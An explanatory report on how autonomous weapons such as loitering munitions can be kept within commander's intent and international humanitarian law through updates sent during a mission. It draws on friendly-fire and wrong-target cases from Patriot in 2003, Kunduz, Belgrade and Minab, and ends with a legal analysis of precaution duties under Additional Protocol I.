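# Keeping autonomous weapons within commander's intent and the law by updating them during operation

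## What guidance does an autonomous weapon act on, and what can change after launch?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes mines, close-in systems that shoot down approaching missiles (at least in some modes), and certain loitering munitions, which fly over an area searching for a target and then strike it. A person decides to launch a loitering munition but cannot know at that moment exactly what it will hit, or when or where, and the situation on the ground can change while it searches.

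Armed forces can try to make up for this by sending the weapon intelligence, orders and restrictions during the mission (the information feed) over a communications channel (the data link). How much the feed can achieve depends on what information and instructions the weapon already has and what its own sensors can detect.

Interest in such weapons is growing in the United States. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

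### Which weapons count as autonomous

Most discussions start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer onto the chosen target by itself. An autonomous weapon system also selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A distant operator supervises the weapon over a data link, but the label describes the weapon's design, so a munition is still classified as operator-supervised after its link fails.

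Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on whether the operator has selected a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who sends a munition after four vehicles that a drone has just filmed is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends it after any vehicle of that model within an area, it is an autonomous weapon.

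The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" homing munitions, provided that tactics and procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. That likelihood depends on information gathered before launch. If the targets move away and something similar takes their place, the seeker may home in on the wrong object, so outdated information is a problem for semi-autonomous weapons too.

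Governments and scholars disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) finds no broadly agreed definition. It calls the American approach, which the ICRC and many campaigners share, the "standard" view, and contrasts it with narrower, "demanding" ones. Two of the narrower definitions bear directly on information feeds. The United Kingdom used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction, though its later doctrine lowered that bar somewhat. China proposed in 2018 that an autonomous weapon is, among other things, one that nobody can terminate once it has started. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson) points out that this would exclude a weapon with even limited human involvement and onboard fail-safes. A munition that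 its operator can recall is therefore not autonomous under the Chinese definition, but under the American one it is autonomous and, because of the recall channel, operator-supervised.

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have moved towards the American side of this argument. Delegates argued over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". Some feared that the word would narrow the definition of an autonomous weapon, presumably because a state could claim that the human who described the target had already identified it. The chair kept the word but added a safeguard. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the target's parameters.

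The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. An automatic United Nations transcript records him saying before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is autonomous if it determines what to engage within a class of targets, but not if the attacking personnel have picked out a particular formation themselves. The United States draws a similar distinction. Lundgren and Wood think the text is too broad because it covers weapons capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, which could include missile interceptors, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

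None of this wording is final. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The American text may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapon autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

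### Law, rules of engagement and intent

Whoever launches a weapon is already under several layers of instruction, the outermost of which is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, as set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC holds that these duties call for human judgement of the particular situation, which the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack cannot delegate to a machine.

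Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when, where, against whom and how force may be used. They may be stricter than the law but may not permit anything it forbids. For example, a government might forbid its forces to fire within 5 km of a border, although the law would allow it, to avoid drawing a neighbouring country into the conflict.

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It should enable subordinates to achieve what the commander wants without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned", according to the Pentagon dictionary quoted by Cherry and Johnson, officers who teach law at the US Naval War College.

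The law and the ROE limit what a force may do, and the commander's intent guides its choice among the permitted actions. Suppose enemy trucks use a bridge to supply the front. The law permits an attack on the bridge as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, but the ROE may still require approval from a higher headquarters. Even with that approval, destroying the bridge would be a blunder if the commander plans to advance over it in the morning.

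Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. The commander gives the platoon a mission and its goals, and the Marines choose how to carry it out, bound throughout by the law, the rules of engagement and standing orders. The comparison is fair for parameters, but a Marine who hears of a truce on the radio can work out that an ambush no longer serves its purpose, even if no order covers the case. It is much harder to say whether software could do anything similar.

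When these layers fail, the result is what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. In the first version of the directive, from 2012, the wording was force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version has no such condition, so a shot at the wrong vehicle would seem to count even if it misses.

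### What can change after launch

Most obviously, the target moves. Friendly troops also move, sometimes onto ground the plan showed as empty, and civilians may flee along the same road that a military column is using.

Other changes affect whether a person or object is a lawful target. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds put him out of the fight, gains protection from attack at that moment. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. Its concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature and are unlikely to become civilian objects between launch and strike, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers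 is a military objective only while it carries them.

Decisions made away from the battlefield can also remove the permission or the reason to attack a target, even if the target hasn't moved or changed in appearance. Staff may add a school that now shelters families to the no-strike list, the register of protected places that forces may not attack. A headquarters may tighten the ROE, or the parties may agree to a ceasefire. The mission may also lose its purpose because the aircraft that the strike was meant to protect have taken another route.

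### Three sources of guidance

An autonomous weapon can learn of these changes, or allow for them, in only three ways.

Planners fix some limits before launch: a description of the target, a search area, a time limit, and places to avoid. They can prepare these carefully with intelligence analysts and lawyers, and the limits still apply if the data link fails. But the limits rest on a forecast of conditions during the operation. The ICRC argues that commanders must therefore assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of activity, and account for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. It considers this possible only under strict constraints. Such a forecast is manageable for twenty minutes over open sea but much harder for two hours over farmland with roads and villages.

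Onboard sensors supply the most recent information about the weapon's immediate surroundings. They measure properties such as heat, shape, movement, sound and radar emissions, and software compares the measurements with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. Sensors can show where a vehicle is now, which no plan can. But each sensor detects only the physical properties it was built to measure. One that picks up radar emissions will not detect a family sheltering beside the transmitter. No sensor can detect a ceasefire, because a vehicle gives off the same heat and has the same outline just after a ceasefire begins as it did just before.

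A human decision made after launch can reach the weapon only through an update sent by data link. Updates can also pass on what other observers have seen, but not what nobody has noticed or reported, and they are useless if they arrive late or not at all. An update must also be in a form the weapon can use. A munition that can calculate its own position can easily follow an order to stay south of a given line, but it would have difficulty following an order to avoid needless harm to refugees.

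| Change after launch | Limits fixed before launch | Onboard sensing | Update by data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | Confine the search to an area | Can detect the new position | Can relay another observer's sighting |
| Civilians arrive | Rule out places where planners expect them | Only with a suitable sensor, and software that acts on its readings | Yes, once someone has seen them |
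| A person surrenders or is wounded | Can rule out people as targets, though not harm to them | Unreliable, as gestures and injuries fit no simple profile | Only if a witness reports in time |
| Friendly forces move | Cover planned positions only | Only if something sets them apart physically | Yes, if they report their position |
| No-strike list grows | Hold the list as it stood at launch | No | Yes |
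| ROE change | Cover only changes known in advance | No | Yes |
| Ceasefire begins | Only if its time and area were known at launch | No | Yes |
| Mission loses its purpose | A time limit shortens the exposure | No | Yes, as a recall or new limits |

For the last four rows the weapon depends on the link, apart from whatever the planners happened to foresee.

### A hypothetical case

A single invented example makes the difficulties easier to follow. Diplomats have also used this method. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops at the 2026 expert talks built around realistic scenarios and questions about international humanitarian law.

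A loitering munition searches a 10 km by 10 km square for up to two hours. It may attack only one type of air-defence vehicle. The commander's intent is to make the area safe for friendly aircraft that will cross it later that day. Planners have checked the square against the no-strike list, the ROE permit attacks on this type of vehicle there, and at launch nobody has reported civilians nearby. At minute 50, a ceasefire takes effect in the northern half of the square, and a column of displaced civilians enters the southern half. The munition can keep searching for another 70 minutes.

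Under the American directive this is an autonomous weapon, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group. An air-defence vehicle is a military objective by nature, so the example does not raise the difficult questions that buses do. However, it goes beyond how armed forces usually use autonomous weapons today. According to the ICRC, most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, many stay fixed in one place, and nearly all have an operator who supervises them in real time.

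Suppose that at minute 55 the munition correctly identifies a vehicle of the right type in the north and destroys it, with every component working as designed. At launch, the commander intended to destroy such vehicles but, with a ceasefire now in force, presumably no longer does. Whether the engagement is unintended therefore depends on whether intention is judged at launch or at the time of the strike, which the directive's definition does not specify. The time of the strike seems the better reading, because the directive elsewhere requires a weapon to terminate an engagement, or obtain further operator input, if it cannot complete the engagement consistently with commander and operator intentions. If only the intention at launch counted, later updates would also be irrelevant to whether an engagement was unintended.

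The south is less clear-cut. The vehicles there remain lawful targets, and the arrival of civilians does not forbid every attack in 50 square kilometres. But it raises the expected harm from an attack close to the column, and someone has to weigh that harm against the value of the particular vehicle. The munition's sensor might register people and carts, but software written to match one vehicle profile might ignore them. At a walking pace of 4 km an hour, the column would also cover about 4.7 km in the 70 minutes left, nearly the full depth of the southern half. One message with a line and a start time would be enough for the ceasefire, but a zone drawn around the civilians at minute 50 would be more than half a kilometre out of place by minute 60. Somebody would have to keep watching the column and sending corrections.

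## What has happened when forces acted on old or missing information?

The munition over the 10 km square is hypothetical, but real forces have attacked the wrong target while someone on their own side had the correct information. Four cases have enough of a public record to trace where that information stopped being passed on: the Patriot shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003, the strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the strike on a school in Iran in 2026. Software did much of the work of deciding what was hostile only in the Patriot case. In the other three, people chose the wrong target.

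### Patriot in Iraq and Kuwait, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software, and launches missiles to intercept the hostile ones. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April.

The coalition knew about the Tornado's flight. The crew had planned the mission under the normal orders and followed the published speeds and heights for the return, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot battery that fired had much poorer information about the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay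 through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links.

Identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic exchange in which a friendly aircraft answers a radio query, should have protected the Tornado anyway, but it failed both at the battery and on the aircraft. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted version, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board thought the missing links to headquarters might have made those codes harder to obtain. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them might not have helped, because a power failure could have stopped the aircraft from answering in either mode.

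Patriot's software classified objects partly by flight profile and partly by whether they answered IFF. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, covered models from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. When the Tornado began its descent, it met those criteria, and the crew's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

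The board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. It used the word to mean that the battery was working on its own, without its usual connections, and the crew made the decision to fire.

The F/A-18 case was almost the reverse, because the units were talking to each other. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Because the reports agreed, operators at all three posts grew "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The published summary did not explain how so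 many people had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the links between air-defence systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". It also described the operating protocol as "largely automatic". That suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

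About 60 Patriot units were watching that traffic, and the panel estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Even software that misclassified only one observation in a million (an invented rate) would produce three false alarms in three million observations, compared with nine real missiles.

The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who operated in that airspace. The commander who reviewed its work added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe return corridors for aircraft, a better shared picture of the airspace and more operator control over major system actions. More operator control would have required retraining as well as new software.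 According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

Central Command's investigation blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement but concluded that the rules did too little to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing on it. A machine that applied the same rules perfectly would presumably have fired too.

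Such mistakes have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had rejoined operations there three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, and its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued just afterwards, gave no cause.

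### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. The hospital had been in US Central Command's no-strike database since October 2014, and MSF sent its coordinates again when the Taliban overran the city. Major General William Hickman, who led the American inquiry, found that five headquarters had received them (*Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, 2016).

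The aircrew had neither the list nor the usual briefing. They took off 69 minutes early to respond to a report of troops under fire, and one of the aircraft's satellite radios failed on the way. General Joseph Votel said in Defense Daily's *Faulty radio communication contributed to deadly C-130 attack on Afghan hospital* that the radio would have received digital information "that would have told them of no-strike areas". It would also have let the crew send a picture to the ground. PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reports that someone emailed the data to the aircraft, but the crew did not have the list in their onboard systems.

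The crew received the correct coordinates of the intended target, a government compound that Afghan special forces were about to clear. But the aircraft had just taken evasive action against an anti-aircraft threat, which made its sensors less precise, and the coordinates seemed to fall in an empty field. The crew searched nearby for something that looked more like a target and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. They asked the American controller on the ground whether this was the right compound. He confirmed it about 15 seconds later, after checking with his commander and the Afghans, although the American ground force could not see either compound.

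The crew came close to correcting the mistake. Once the aircraft was directly over the city, an operator pointed a sensor at the original coordinates and saw the compound that the Afghans meant. The crew asked for a description of the target and were told it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly matched, so they went back to it. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague". They also asked which rule of engagement authorised the attack, and the controller cited collective self-defence. Hickman found that the ground commander's intent did not fit that rule and that the commander lacked the authority for it.

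The gunship fired 211 rounds at the hospital in 30 minutes, killing at least 30 people and wounding 37. MSF later raised its count to 42 dead, a figure the US government has not verified, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The crew never checked the building's coordinates against the no-strike list and did not send them to a higher headquarters until seconds before firing. The attack began at 2:08 a.m. MSF began alerting American officials at 2:19, but the officials took almost twenty minutes to realize that a US aircraft was hitting the hospital, and the firing stopped at about 2:38.

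General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, replaced Hickman's recommendations with his own list, which kept several of Hickman's points. Headquarters had to issue a targeting procedure that explained how to use the no-strike list. Subordinate commands had to have fallback communications in case a system failed, and to update their risk assessments when conditions changed during a mission. According to the Press Herald, Votel said the military also began requiring crews to have no-strike data loaded into the aircraft beforehand.

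All of this comes from the American military's inquiry into itself, although the team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff. MSF called for an independent investigation and found it "incomprehensible" that commanders had not called off the attack under the circumstances they described.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

An American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The databases were wrong in this case, whereas in Kunduz the database was right but the aircraft could not access it. The main official accounts are a statement that Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering delivered to the Chinese government in June 1999 and testimony that Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet gave to Congress in July.

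The embassy had moved to a new building in 1996. Foreign diplomats, many Belgrade residents and some Americans who had visited it knew where it was. But the targeting staff's maps did not show the embassy there, and the military's databases of protected sites still had the old address.

The CIA had proposed a different target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. An officer estimated its position by comparing its street address with the numbering on nearby streets. This technique is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb, and it led him to the embassy instead. Reviewers then checked the location against several databases, but none of them recorded an embassy there, so checking more than one added almost nothing. In the days before the attack, an intelligence officer told colleagues he doubted the building was the right one, but nobody stopped the attack.

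The bombs hit the coordinates that planners had chosen, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty other people. Pickering told the Chinese government that American agencies would report embassy moves explicitly, update no-strike databases faster and consult other governments about where their diplomatic missions were. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. China rejected the explanation that the attack was a mistake, and the public evidence for that explanation comes largely from the US government, which carried out the attack.

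### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, on land that had once been part of it. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, but images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026). By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard,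 apparently playing.

Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that at least one American analyst had recorded changes to the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Central Command used the outdated information to produce coordinates for the strike.

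Several checks that might have caught the error had grown weaker. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said that the demand for so many had left less time to finalise them. Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs. With it, much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

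Death counts differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175, most of them children, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. Bloomberg's figure is the safest to use for now because it is a minimum and the most recent of the four. Only Bloomberg and Iranian state media count children separately.

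In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon began its own full investigation in March but has not released the findings, though officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. What is known of the findings, including the role of old data, comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. Their accounts have been consistent since March, but several outlets may be drawing on the same few people.

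The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because images of that age would date from around 2019, when commercial satellites had already recorded the walls, the separate entrances and the football pitch. Either the images were older than reported or the people who looked at them did not recognise a school.

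No official recommendations have appeared. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions have already caught some anomalies.

### Which causes would carry over to an autonomous weapon

Some of these errors depended on human habits that software need not share. The American ground force in Kunduz had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. The gunship crew had the right coordinates but disregarded them because another building looked more like the target. A weapon restricted to fixed coordinates would not have searched for another target, and one that carried a no-strike list could have automatically blocked fire on any listed position.

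However, an autonomous weapon searches for its own targets, and its target profile may also match things it should not attack. Patriot's criteria for a missile fitted a descending Tornado, and the description "a walled compound with an arched gate" fitted the hospital about as well as the intended target. Designers can tighten a profile, but then the weapon will overlook more real targets. That could be fatal for a missile defence battery. A munition that hunts vehicles may only miss an opportunity, so commanders can reasonably demand a much closer match from it.

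The ratio of friendly or civilian objects to real targets matters just as much. Patriot's software encountered thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, and a munition searching an area with roads and villages may pass many civilian vehicles for every military one. Even if the munition rarely misidentifies an object, most of its attacks could still be wrong. Tests on a range full of military targets would give little indication of how often that would happen.

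A no-strike check also depends on the weapon correctly locating its aim point. When the Kunduz crew first plotted the coordinates, their sensors were imprecise, so a building a few hundred metres from the true target became a plausible candidate. Software with a similar error could check the wrong position against an accurate list.

Removing the crew would also remove the last people who could have doubts. In most of these cases someone did have doubts: a member of the gunship crew, the intelligence officer before Belgrade, and the analyst who noted the changes in Minab. None of them prevented the attack, so these cases give only weak support for keeping a person close to the decision. The gunship crew repeatedly asked for clarification and got confident but wrong answers. The other two worked far from the weapon, in jobs that would still exist if the weapon were autonomous. Whether anyone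 acts on such doubts depends on how the organisation handles them.

Misplaced trust would also remain a problem with autonomous weapons. Patriot crews learned to trust their software, and some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, although its maker had not promised that it would. People earlier in the targeting process may assume that an autonomous weapon's sensors will catch their mistakes, while its designers may assume that planners have checked the target area.

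### Where a working feed would have helped

A data link can deliver a fact only if somebody has recorded it correctly and connected that record to the link. The five attacks look quite different from one another on these two conditions.

| Attack | Where the correct information was | Where it stopped | Would a working data link have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | With the people who had planned the flight | At a battery without its communications equipment | Probably, if the identification arrived within about a minute |
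| F/A-18, 2003 | Presumably with the Navy and the air planners | Before it reached the two batteries and the command centre | Not the links they had, which spread the mistake |
| Kunduz, 2015 | In the no-strike database and at five headquarters | At the failed radio and the unloaded list | Probably, if the crew or software had checked the building's position |
| Belgrade, 1999 | With people who knew the new embassy | Before it reached the databases | No |
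| Minab, 2026 | In a separate intelligence system and in public imagery | Before it reached the targeting database | No, unless someone first corrected the database |

Kunduz is the strongest case for a feed, but even there a feed would only probably have prevented the attack. The aircraft's radio link to the ground controller worked throughout, and the crew received the false confirmation and the wrong ROE over it. A second channel carrying the no-strike list would have contradicted the controller, and the crew would have had to decide which to believe. An autonomous weapon would need a rule for such conflicts written in advance. The safest rule is probably that a restriction always overrides a permission, since a mistaken refusal in Kunduz would have deprived the Afghan force of some support, whereas the mistaken attack killed at least 30 people.

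The same night also shows the limits of a recall message. Most of the 19 minutes between the first call from MSF and the end of the attack was spent finding out whose aircraft was firing and getting word to someone who could stop it. A faster link to the gunship would have saved little of that time. Seeing at once which aircraft was attacking which coordinates would have helped headquarters more, but for that a weapon has to send reports as well as receive messages. Even then, a munition that destroys itself in its only strike has to receive the warning before it hits.

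In the F/A-18 case, more connection between posts made matters worse, because each post took the others' reports as support for its own when all were making the same kind of mistake about the same jet. Autonomous weapons that shared detections could reinforce one another's mistakes faster than people can. A report from another weapon with the same sensor and software is weak confirmation, because whatever fooled the first may well fool the second. Confirmation from a different kind of source, such as a flight plan, is much stronger.

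Belgrade and Minab are the cases that better communication links would have been least likely to prevent. Even if the Tomahawks could have taken new orders until impact, nobody would have sent any, because the people in charge believed the missiles were flying towards a military site. If the missiles had queried the database in flight, they would have received a new reply containing the same old classification, based on facts about ten years out of date. A time stamp on such a record would need to show when someone last checked the site itself, because the time of the last transmission doesn't show how old the underlying information is.

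Work done long before launch would have helped in both places: connecting the analyst's system to the targeting database, and sending someone to check a street address. Sensors could conceivably provide a late safeguard. A weapon able to recognise a playground might have broken off its attack over Minab if its designers had thought of playgrounds and the children were outside. In Belgrade, the embassy was an office building mistaken for another office building, so there might have been little for a sensor to detect.

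These five attacks are all cases in which something went wrong. They exclude attacks that a timely message stopped, so they can't show how often feeds succeed, and they are too few to show which kind of failure is most common. They do suggest where to look for failures in the invented case of the munition over the 10 km square. If the ceasefire order reaches the headquarters but not the munition, the failure resembles Kunduz, and a better link would help. If an analyst logs the civilian column in a system that the munition's operators never open, the failure resembles Minab, and the link could work for the whole 70 minutes without carrying any information about the column.

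## What does the law require when the facts change after launch?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, places duties on the people who carry out attacks. Those duties apply equally to a rifle shot and to a munition that spends two hours searching for a target. The treaty does not mention data links, and lawyers disagree about what the duties require once a weapon is in the air and the facts have changed.

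### The duties that matter after launch

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Operations include more than attacks, so the duty applies even while a munition is only flying or searching. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen cites a cyber warfare manual he helped write. The manual's experts read "constant" as a duty to stay aware of the situation throughout an operation, including after preparations end.

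Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The treaty sets no percentage of certainty, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold, partly because forces don't choose targets that way in practice. If they are right, there is also no fixed age at which a report becomes too old to rely on. A ten-minute-old sighting may be good enough for a radar on a bare hilltop but useless for a lorry in traffic.

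Article 57(2)(b) comes closest to addressing updates. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a centre for humanitarian law, concludes that parties cannot rely only on their earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. However, the article's reasons for cancelling do not include a ceasefire, new rules of engagement or the loss of the mission's purpose.

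Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Nobody may target people they recognise, or should in the circumstances recognise, as *hors de combat*. An artillery crew does not break this rule by failing to notice a surrender in a trench 20 km away, and the operators of a munition could make the same defence. The defence would be much weaker if they had expected the enemy to surrender during the battle and had sent in a weapon that seeks out people.

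The munition in the invented case targets vehicles, so Article 41 applies to it less directly. If the crew of an air-defence vehicle climb out and raise a white flag, the vehicle is still a lawful target. The treaty's proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to the surrendered crew beside the vehicle must also be weighed.

Several military powers, including the United States and Israel, have not ratified the Protocol. They are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Jensen, who is otherwise permissive about autonomous weapons, treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as customary law that binds every state. The customary precautions also apply in civil wars.

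| Rule | What it requires | Who owes the duty, according to the text | Does it bind non-parties as custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians | Not specified | Yes |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to verify the target | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Yes |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | All feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Yes |
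| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Not specified | Yes, as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend |
| Article 41 | Not to target people who are out of the fight | Not specified | Yes |
| Article 36 | Legal review of new weapons | The state that develops or acquires the weapon | Disputed |

The treaty requires a state to cancel an attack once the problem is apparent, while customary law imposes a slightly weaker duty to do everything feasible to cancel it. If nobody can contact the munition, this difference could decide whether the state has broken the law.

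### What "feasible" means, and who owes the duties

States commonly define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, considering all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, lists some of these circumstances, including the urgency of destroying the target, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces, the available alternatives, and the need to save certain weapons for more important or more dangerous targets later. A commander with six munitions that can receive updates and sixty that can't may therefore have a good reason to hold back the six, but that reason would be poor if the other sixty were about to search a town.

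The duty to verify is judged by effort, so a force that did everything feasible and still hit a school has not broken it. The United Nations mission that examined the Minab strike found that the United States had not done everything feasible. An out-of-date database can therefore be a legal failing as well as a technical one.

All these duties belong to people. In its papers to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has argued that the law binds those who use a weapon and does not require the weapon itself to make legal determinations. After holding workshops on the question, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) found apparent agreement among states that people may use autonomous functions to support and even implement parts of the judgements the law requires. It also found wide agreement that such reliance has limits.

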